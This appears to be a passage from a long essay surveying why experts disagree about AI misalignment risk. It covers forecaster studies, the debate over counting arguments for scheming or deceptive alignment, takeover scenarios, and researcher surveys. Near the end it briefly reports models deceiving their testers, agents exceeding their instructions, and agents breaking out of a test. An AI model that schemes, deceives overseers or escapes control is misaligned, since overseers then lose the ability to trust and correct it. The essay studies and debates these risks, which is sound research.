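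The groups also differed over how much a theoretical argument can show. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would believe there was a solution that should work, at least in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. The median skeptic's estimate would not change, because skeptics gave little weight to the theoretical problem to begin with. Skeptics cared more about events, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own or a company shutting down an expensive system because it had sought power.

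The skeptics' doubts about long arguments have some merit. Stella, a concerned participant, summarized them by saying that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. Checking each listed step is not enough, because the error may be in a step that nobody has thought of. But direct evidence of a catastrophe may come too late to act on. MIRI raised this objection to relying on experiments, and it is a reason to take the theory seriously despite its record.

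The underlying disagreement was about who has the burden of proof. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both sides can support their view by multiplying probabilities. If extinction depends on five premises that are each 80% likely, the risk is about 33%, but if survival depends on five safeguards that each have an 80% chance of holding, the risk is about 67%. Choosing between these calculations depends on what a person thinks will happen if nobody does anything special, which is roughly what Page and Bensinger were arguing about when they discussed the burden of proof.

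In his post on mindset disagreements, Bensinger saw conservative standards of evidence among ML researchers. These standards are consistent with the skeptics' distrust of theory, and they weaken his other explanation, that few researchers know the argument in detail. Both explanations could still be true of different people, or even of the same person, since someone who distrusts long speculative arguments is less likely to read one.

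*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on Lex Fridman's podcast from the business school INSEAD, sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, claims about causes, and moral judgments. It starts from the observation that the two sides remain divided although both want AI to benefit humanity. In these terms, the forecasters' dispute was mostly about causes, such as whether training produces dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. Moral differences seem to have mattered little. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another skeptic thought governments should react the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. Both were skeptical about the probability but did not think the danger too remote to act on.

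The disagreement may also have causes unrelated to the reasons people give. The institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email. Some early readers suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences, but this is a guess because nobody measured the participants' personalities.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

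At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups' forecasts were much closer on this question. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

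| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The table suggests that a good part of the dispute was about timing, although the medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 people would develop AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (90% among skeptics, 88% among the concerned). But the groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

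In interviews, several skeptics told the researchers they expected that a long tail of important jobs would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of the cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

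The 30% and 40% estimates cover a list of harms that includes those people cause by misusing AI, so they don't show that the two groups agree about the misalignment argument. The skeptics were somewhat more worried than the concerned that misuse would badly reduce human well-being by 2100 (4% against 2%). The possibility closest to the argument is that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, for which the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%. The groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100 (32% for the concerned, 1% for the skeptics), so their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

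A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary thought the focus on extinction was misleading. The reader largely shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. They also asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people simply took advice from systems that represented their interests, or if people gradually became artificial intelligences themselves. Some of the 405-year difference may come from participants interpreting the questions differently.

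### From superforecasters to ML researchers

The study can show that some informed people remain unconvinced. It is much weaker evidence about why ML researchers doubt the argument, because at most two of the 11 skeptics were ML researchers. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world events over periods of up to about two years, and some of them admitted that technical questions were beyond their expertise. An ML researcher who thinks that training will instill the right goals may have a specific technical reason that superforecasters might never have raised in 80 hours of discussion.

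The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, had thought about the subject and could defend their views. Such people are probably the hardest to persuade. Most ML researchers are less skeptical than the skeptics in this group. In the 2022 survey that Bensinger cited, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is about a hundred times the skeptics' median here, though the survey used a looser definition. Many ML researchers fall between the two groups, and some may never have settled on an opinion. The collaboration therefore doesn't contradict Gates's finding that a conversation can have a lasting effect on a researcher who hasn't thought much about the subject.

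The concerned side was unrepresentative in a different way, because Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended many of its members. This was a sensible way to find good advocates, and it addresses the complaint that the tournament had left out people who could make the case well. But their agreement, like that of any group with shared funders and friends, is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Their median of 25% reflects what that circle believed in the spring of 2023, and by the end of May some of them had already changed their minds in response to the news.

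## Alignment researchers who reject parts of the argument

Some of the best-informed critics of the misalignment argument are alignment researchers. They have read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and most know far more about training AI systems than the superforecasters do, but each rejects at least one step of the argument. Nearly all still think the risk deserves serious work.

### Garfinkel on the classic scenario

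Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told a London conference of effective altruists in 2018 that the published case for AI risk was not decisive. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018) describes a story that recurs in much of that writing, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its makers then give it a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclip production, and it pursues the goal so literally that it takes over the world's resources.

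Garfinkel saw little reason to expect one system to jump ahead like that. He also thought the story had events in the wrong order, because ML researchers usually choose a goal or source of feedback first, and it then shapes the system as the system gradually becomes capable. He was not convinced that human preferences are too subtle to teach, either. Programs have learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either.

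His doubt about jumps mainly concerns premise 4, because people have more time to correct a system that improves slowly. His other two objections concern premise 2, the difficulty of giving a system the intended goal. The face example is the weakest of the three, because a program could learn to recognize what people want without being inclined to act on it.

Garfinkel also asked whether anyone could do much about AI so early. An Englishman who foresaw the industrial revolution in 1780 could hardly have done anything that would reliably help people today. Yet Garfinkel ended the talk by recommending AI safety and governance as among the most promising areas to work in. He knew of no cause with a decisive argument behind it, and probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI's long-term problems.

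Garfinkel was not a technical researcher, but he gave the talk partly because he could find so little written skepticism to recommend. A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, put it more bluntly: "We have no good critics." Skeptics such as Ng and LeCun thought the arguments were so obviously wrong that they saw no point in examining them at length.

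By 2020 Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. In an online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that many people in the community seemed to have made the same shift over the previous two or three years. This puzzled him, because critics could have made most of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and some had.

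Another participant remembered few individuals changing their minds. They thought that younger people with ML backgrounds had instead joined, and that these people tended to agree with Paul Christiano more than with MIRI. Rohin Shah, one of the people they had in mind, replied that his own memory was closer to Garfinkel's. He added that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave had not started out in ML, and suspected that they had all turned to it because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach.

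The same participant had shared an office for months with people whose views on AI risk they thought were badly wrong, but had never discussed the subject with them.

### Why Shah expected people to fix the problem

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Shah, Christiano, Gleave and Robin Hanson, who all thought that AI safety would probably turn out well "by default". Shah summarized the conversations in a special edition of his Alignment Newsletter.

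Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without further work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. He expected faults to appear in weaker systems first and ML researchers to correct them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its owner. He also doubted the strong form of premise 3. Systems that learn from rewards seemed to him like a collection of rules of thumb, with no single objective they would defend at all costs. Humans don't fully pursue power and survival either, and other people can talk them into changing their goals.

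He was optimistic even though he accepted most of premise 1 and took seriously one of the mechanisms that worry pessimists. He very roughly estimated a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years. If it came that soon and from essentially current methods, he thought there was a 70% chance that it would contain something like a learned planner, which searches for ways to achieve an objective.

But he relied heavily on gradual progress. If capability jumped suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of this than of his other figures. Together the two numbers show how unlikely he thought a jump was. If *j* is the probability of a jump and *d* is the risk without one, then

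0.7*j* + *d*(1 − *j*) = 0.1

Even if *d* were zero, *j* could be at most 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Someone who agreed with Shah about everything except how likely the jump was could therefore be several times more worried than he was. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same question in 2008 without settling it.

Shah thought another likely source of disagreement was that he expected ML researchers to solve the underlying problem, while more pessimistic colleagues expected them to patch it in a way that would fail on stronger systems. He didn't know why their intuitions differed.

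Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, gave about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position would suggest. He wasn't convinced that anyone would build an AI that could defeat humanity starting with no resources or legal protection. His simpler case for safety work was that some organizations were trying very hard to build AGI, success would transform the world, and the field was not doing the careful engineering such a technology needs.

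### Christiano, Ngo and Yudkowsky

Christiano told AI Impacts that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve this. He was then at OpenAI and had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback that companies later used for chatbots. Since developers will try to make AI do what they want, he asked how strong the reasons were to expect them to fail. He found the treacherous turn plausible, but he saw several ways things could still go well, any one of which would be enough. The problem might never arise, modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems.

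Yudkowsky thought this far too hopeful, and in September 2021 MIRI began hosting written discussions between the two sides. Yudkowsky talked at length with Christiano, who had left OpenAI early that year and founded the Alignment Research Center, and with Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. Several other researchers joined in. MIRI began publishing the transcripts that November.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could do enough good to protect the world without being dangerous itself. Yudkowsky argued that any system able to do something that difficult would have to be very good at finding plans that work, and that this skill is dangerous whatever the task. Ngo thought a system might do valuable intellectual work, such as alignment research, without developing large-scale goals of its own. They disagreed about how useful a system can be before premise 3 applies to it.

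Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sharper breaks. Their forecasts for the next few years were so hard to tell apart that they had great trouble finding anything to bet on. They eventually recorded one clear difference, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

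AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had thought the result only about twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who began by thinking the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky about a 67% chance. Their bet also concerned only what AI systems could do, not what goals they would have.

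Yudkowsky did not win over Ngo or Christiano. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and Christiano responded with a list of points where he agreed and disagreed. He agreed that there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that this might happen soon, and that many alignment projects did not address the main difficulties.

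Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky was about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky says that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system could take over if it wanted to. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before that point. The second claim may be false even if the first is true. Christiano also expected weaker AI systems to speed up research of every kind, including alignment research, long before any AI could overpower humanity with some exotic technology.

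Christiano rejects much of the best-known reasoning for AI risk, but in April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, close to the concerned forecasters' median for existential catastrophe that spring.

### The counting argument

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, attacked premise 2 more directly. In March 2023 he wrote a reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had compared training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so on this analogy a trained AI may also end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Pope answered that evolution shaped only the genes that set up a person's learning. He thought learning within one lifetime was a closer parallel to training, and that experience influences people's values much more directly. Yudkowsky commented that the post was long and asked Pope for his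 strongest point.

The following year Pope and Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, turned to scheming, also known as deceptive alignment. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. If training tended to produce schemers, the small failures Shah relied on might never appear. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith had estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer if the AI had goals and was sophisticated enough to scheme.

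Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, took aim at an argument that Carlsmith had set out in this report:

1. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well is a means to that goal.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers with high reward than possible non-schemers.
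4. Other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

The company AI may keep honest books because it wants honest books, but that is only one possible goal. An AI that wanted to hoard computers, cover the Earth in solar panels or prove theorems forever would also keep honest books for as long as the auditor could replace it. On this argument, the AI probably has one of these other goals.

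Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network has to answer ten yes-or-no questions and is trained on the right answers to six of them. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the other four, and only one is entirely right. If every way is equally likely, the network will get at least one answer wrong 15 times out of 16, and the odds get much worse as the number of untrained questions grows.

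They worked this out for a real experiment, in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 of them. The number of ways to answer those 992 problems correctly and the rest in any way at all is 19,999 multiplied by itself nearly 100 million times. Almost none of these ways amount to addition, but the network still learned to add.

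Belrose and Pope cited an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad solutions. Researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Many such networks exist, often very close to the good ones, yet ordinary training almost never produces them.

The inference from 3 to 4 is therefore unreliable. Training does not select systems at random, so it may not produce a system with a given property even if most possible systems have it. Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor one. The rule works for a die only because its makers designed it to land on each side equally often.

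### What one should count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment, accepted that the argument fails if one counts behaviors, but denied that he had ever argued that way. He said one should count the ways of building a system, because a network can produce the same behavior with many internal settings.

A toy network with 100 switches shows why this matters. If the rule for addition uses 20 switches, the other 80 can be in any position, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the network can add. If memorizing the training answers uses 60, the other 40 are free, so 2⁴⁰ settings memorize them, whatever they do with new problems. Settings that add therefore outnumber settings that memorize by about a trillion to one. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize, so the comparison with addition no longer refutes it.

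It does not follow that schemers outnumber honest systems. Imagine two equally capable planners. Making one of them want exactly what its designers want uses up *g* switches. The other can want nearly anything, but the machinery for pretending uses up *s* switches. Schemers then outnumber honest systems by

2^(*g* − *s*) to 1

With *g* = 30 and *s* = 10, there are about a million schemers for each honest system. Swapping the two values reverses the ratio. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network, and Hubinger agreed that researchers don't yet understand networks well enough to do the count properly.

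Steven Byrnes thought *s* would be small in the cases that matter, because a system powerful enough to threaten humanity can already make long-term plans and mislead people, so scheming would need little extra machinery. He conceded that lying also takes extra computation each time, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thought this might make very little difference. Carlsmith gave the extra work of scheming more weight than the simplicity of a schemer's goals.

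Carlsmith had noted in his report that discussions of simplicity were often vague about what "simple" meant. He also told Belrose and Pope that he preferred a looser version of the argument. He took the possibility of scheming seriously because many goals could lead to it and he knew of no strong reason to think training avoids them. He compared this reasoning to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, even though the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. We have learned something about Bob and golf, but not much about where he had dinner.

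Networks' ability to learn addition is evidence about whether they will scheme only if whatever makes training favor addition also makes it avoid scheming. Belrose and Pope suggested some candidates. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only a little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically on a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Carlsmith answered that a schemer is consistent in another sense, because it pursues the same goal throughout. He was keen to see evidence of this kind developed, and said that if it were good, the counting argument would matter much less.

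Belrose and Pope also doubted that AI systems would have goals in the required sense. They imagined a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model proposed an enormous number of plans, they expected the chosen one to be absurd, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they did not expect it to involve blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is an objection to premise 3 but not to premise 2, because choosing a plan that never gets to the operation is still a failure of alignment.

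They concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism of the counting argument is good, but it doesn't support a figure that low. Refuting someone's only reason for a belief returns them to their earlier view, and they would need positive evidence to be 99.9% sure of the opposite. Carlsmith also pointed out that his report made two other arguments for scheming, which the essay did not discuss. One critic noted that people scheme fairly often. Belrose answered that future AIs would be "much more aligned than humans", because people will have far more control over them.

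### Turner's narrower target

In March 2024 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had seen a draft of the essay, made a related argument. He had spent his doctorate proving theorems about power-seeking, including the 2021 result about keeping options open. He called these papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had put into them.

Turner thought that some of the field's founding texts misunderstood rewards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning will seek to maximize its reward signal. Turner said that in practice the reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that it doesn't have to become the system's goal. He noted that Bostrom had called reinforcement learning unpromising for alignment, although companies later used it to make chatbots much better behaved. He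 did accept one good counterargument, that human brains also learn from rewards and people often do come to care about something close to the reward.

Turner argued that there was almost no evidence that a language model with light further training on human feedback would start to scheme by itself. He explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, and he worried about people turning AI into agents and putting them to work on large projects. Hubinger thought scheming unlikely in models that had only learned to predict text, but feared that it would arise in later training. The two men therefore disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Companies have since begun routinely training models to work independently on long tasks, so much of current AI falls under Turner's exception.

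The exchange was tense. Hubinger thought Belrose and Pope had not understood the argument they were attacking. Turner answered that he had discussed the argument with dozens of people and none had mentioned Hubinger's version, so nobody could have been expected to know it. When Turner published his own essay, he predicted that Hubinger would say he had misunderstood too, and he declared the matter settled until someone wrote down a better argument. But they did agree that counting behaviors doesn't work, and that nobody can yet count network settings accurately enough. Carlsmith was more welcoming. He thanked Belrose and Pope for their essay and said it would be very good news if all the arguments for scheming were wrong, and that this would lower his estimate of the overall risk.

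### How far alignment researchers disagree

Surveys are a better guide than published essays to how common such doubts are, because the essays come from people who like to argue. In 2021 Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. It was 20% when he asked about the harm from too little technical safety research. Some respondents put the risk at a few percent and others at more than 90%, and they added many caveats to their answers.

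Open Philanthropy published reviews of Carlsmith's report by alignment researchers, philosophers and others, and their estimates of the risk varied similarly widely. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its estimate of 5% by 2070 was "much too low" and put the figure above 77%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave 9%, and Garfinkel gave less than 1%. The reviewers had all worked through the same premises, so this range cannot be due to some of them not having heard the argument.

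FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) looked at the reasons behind such numbers through interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have agreed with one of these groups, because the interviews didn't always cover the same points. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views. The sample was not random, and it included nobody from MIRI, so it probably underrepresents the most pessimistic researchers.

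Turner was one of the two who rejected the story. He said current models had not turned out to be literal-minded genies, since a person can ask for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because someone had told it to. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, which she considered about five times as likely.

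The interviews don't fit Garfinkel's impression that the community had turned against sudden jumps in progress. Four of the five people who gave a view thought progress would probably be very rapid once AI could do AI research, though one of the four expected the transition to last from several months to a couple of years. In 2019 Gleave had doubted that an AI could overcome humanity without resources of its own, but he now said that even a system no more capable than he was could pose a serious risk if it could make a thousand copies of itself and run them cheaply.

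Bensinger says people are skeptical because few ML researchers know the argument in detail. That can't explain why Garfinkel, Shah, Christiano and Turner reject parts of it, since they know it as well as almost anyone. But equally well-informed people hold Soares's view, so we can't tell who is right from how much they know. Their disagreement suggests that if every ML researcher read the whole literature, their views would still span much of the same range.

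### What they have written since

By 2025 researchers had published several experiments in which models deceived the people testing them, and in 2026 some AI agents outside the laboratory went well beyond their instructions. The argument over counting continued regardless. After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, one LessWrong reader revisited Belrose and Pope's essay, judged its main point important and underappreciated, and gave it a grudging rating of +9. The reader's example was a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the fault. If training picked goals at random from all those that fit the data, such a small change should not have been enough.

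Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that a schemer with any goal would pass every training test, so more varied tests would not expose it. The reader then cut the rating to +1. This is one of the few recorded cases in the dispute of an argument publicly changing someone's mind, and the change favored the pessimists.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, another LessWrong post, published in May 2026, argues that "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen. It compares this to an old puzzle about circles. An equilateral triangle is drawn with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line is drawn from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if the two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if a random point is picked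 along a radius and the line is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is picked at random inside the circle.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of choosing. The post's writer replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether training produces friendliness as easily. By the end, the writer agreed that counting gives some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope would allow, and the commenter agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out what training does.

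Hubinger, who had defended the counting argument in 2024, wrote in November 2025 that most current models were fairly well aligned. He still considered alignment a hard, unsolved problem because he expected the most difficult cases to come from systems that people can no longer supervise directly and that have trained on long real-world tasks. Turner suggested in 2025 that models might learn to misbehave partly from the many texts that predict they will, including the alignment literature. Misalignment would then be a fault in the training data that developers could correct, and this explanation does not depend on any assumption about what most possible goals are like. Christiano has written little publicly about these disputes since joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

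Shah and Turner both co-wrote a long paper on AGI safety that Google DeepMind published in April 2025. It keeps Shah's assumption that progress will be roughly continuous, so that developers can test their methods on weaker systems first. It also proposes monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defense in case training fails and the model works against its developers. Both men helped plan for this danger, although Turner had written a year earlier that he saw almost no evidence for one version of it, and Shah had thought that people would probably fix such faults in time.

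## Whether arguments or events have changed researchers' minds

AI researchers think catastrophe is more likely than they did in 2016, and a few of the most eminent have reversed their views. Alignment researchers' twenty years of explaining may have caused this shift, or it might have happened anyway once ChatGPT came out. If arguments change minds, people who hear one should become more worried even when the technology hasn't changed. Opinion should shift after new systems and accidents if events change minds, including among researchers nobody has tried to persuade. In the best-documented cases both contributed, because a new system alarmed someone who had known the argument for years.

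### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues. One was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

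*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that audience members answered before and after the event. AI did not change in the hour between the surveys, so this is a fairly direct test of what argument can do. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

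The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice. Those who knew least moved most:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
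| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is better evidence of persuasion than Field's short reading test. It also suggests that arguments have less effect on people who have already heard them, and most of Field's respondents already knew something about the alignment problem.

The audience did not represent the ML profession well, however. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and before the talk they already put the risk at ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a warning may feel they ought to report more worry. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again months later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and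 his co-author was the man who had interviewed him.

We can learn very little from the ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten moved up.

### What Hinton and Bengio say changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton knew part of the argument at least eight years before he acted on it. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is close to accepting premise 4. But he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he continued his research. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

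Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind partly because of what language models could do. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, although he estimated that it had at most a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He took this as a sign that it might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

Hinton also credits his own research with changing his mind. Trying to design computers that use as little power as a brain led him to compare the two. Thousands of identical copies of a digital system can each learn something different and pool it almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly. This is an argument rather than an event, but he reached it through his own work, not by reading the alignment literature. He also uses that literature's central idea when he says that a system that can set its own subgoals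 will soon find that getting more control helps with nearly all of them.

Yoshua Bengio has said he had little excuse for being surprised, since he already knew the arguments about AI risk. He had read Russell's book on the subject, his students had raised it with him, and in 2019 he took part in the exchange about the coffee robot. He has said that he looked away because he wanted to feel good about his work. ChatGPT made him take the risk seriously. He had assumed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries off, but in the summer of 2023 he told the US Senate that superhuman AI might come within five to 20 years. He also began to think about what his young grandson's life would be like.

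New systems mainly changed both men's views on premise 1, the expectation of very capable AI, by leading them to expect it soon enough to matter. They already had reasons to think such AI would be hard to control. Without those reasons, they would have welcomed a program that explains jokes. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and was not alarmed, so the systems alone were not enough to cause alarm.

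These are also two people's recollections of why they changed their minds, given mostly to journalists. A person may credit the evening with the chatbot without recalling the ten years of conversations that prepared them for it.

### Ten years of surveys

Surveys cover many more people, but in less detail. Katja Grace has led AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, compares them with the earlier rounds and is the source of the dates here.

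| Year of survey | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median risk | The risk in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, from such machines |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | The same |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | The same |

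Researchers' forecasts of machine intelligence and their estimates of the risk changed at different times. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings, and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. Researchers brought their forecasts forward by 12 years, the largest jump in the series, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. If events or famous advocates had a strong and immediate effect on worry, it should have appeared in the 2023 survey.

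The mean answer rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. The median doubled over the same period, but that overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more people choose the higher figure.

The newest figures appeared two months after AI agents had broken out of a test at OpenAI. But AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't be a reaction to anything that happened in 2026.

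The samples changed too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at two ML conferences, 21% of whom replied. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 author addresses from six conferences and journals, and 10% replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

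A different team surveyed the same kind of people in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5% in 2016. So the median did not climb steadily before ChatGPT, even though the years between the surveys brought AlphaGo Zero, the first large language models and a good deal of outreach.

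### Ten percent and three percent

In the summer of 2024, a few months before AI Impacts' last survey round, a group at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues classified 3,718 written answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

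The same researcher could easily have contributed to both results. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending human civilization may still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

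The 3.4% also leaves out some answers that belong with the misalignment argument. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because an answer could fall into up to three categories, the four together cover at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, noted that the language of existential risk had spread beyond its original niche but remained a small part of the whole.

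Wording affects the answers even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5% to the broad question and 10% to the narrow one, probably because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. That spread is wider than most of the year-to-year changes people want to explain.

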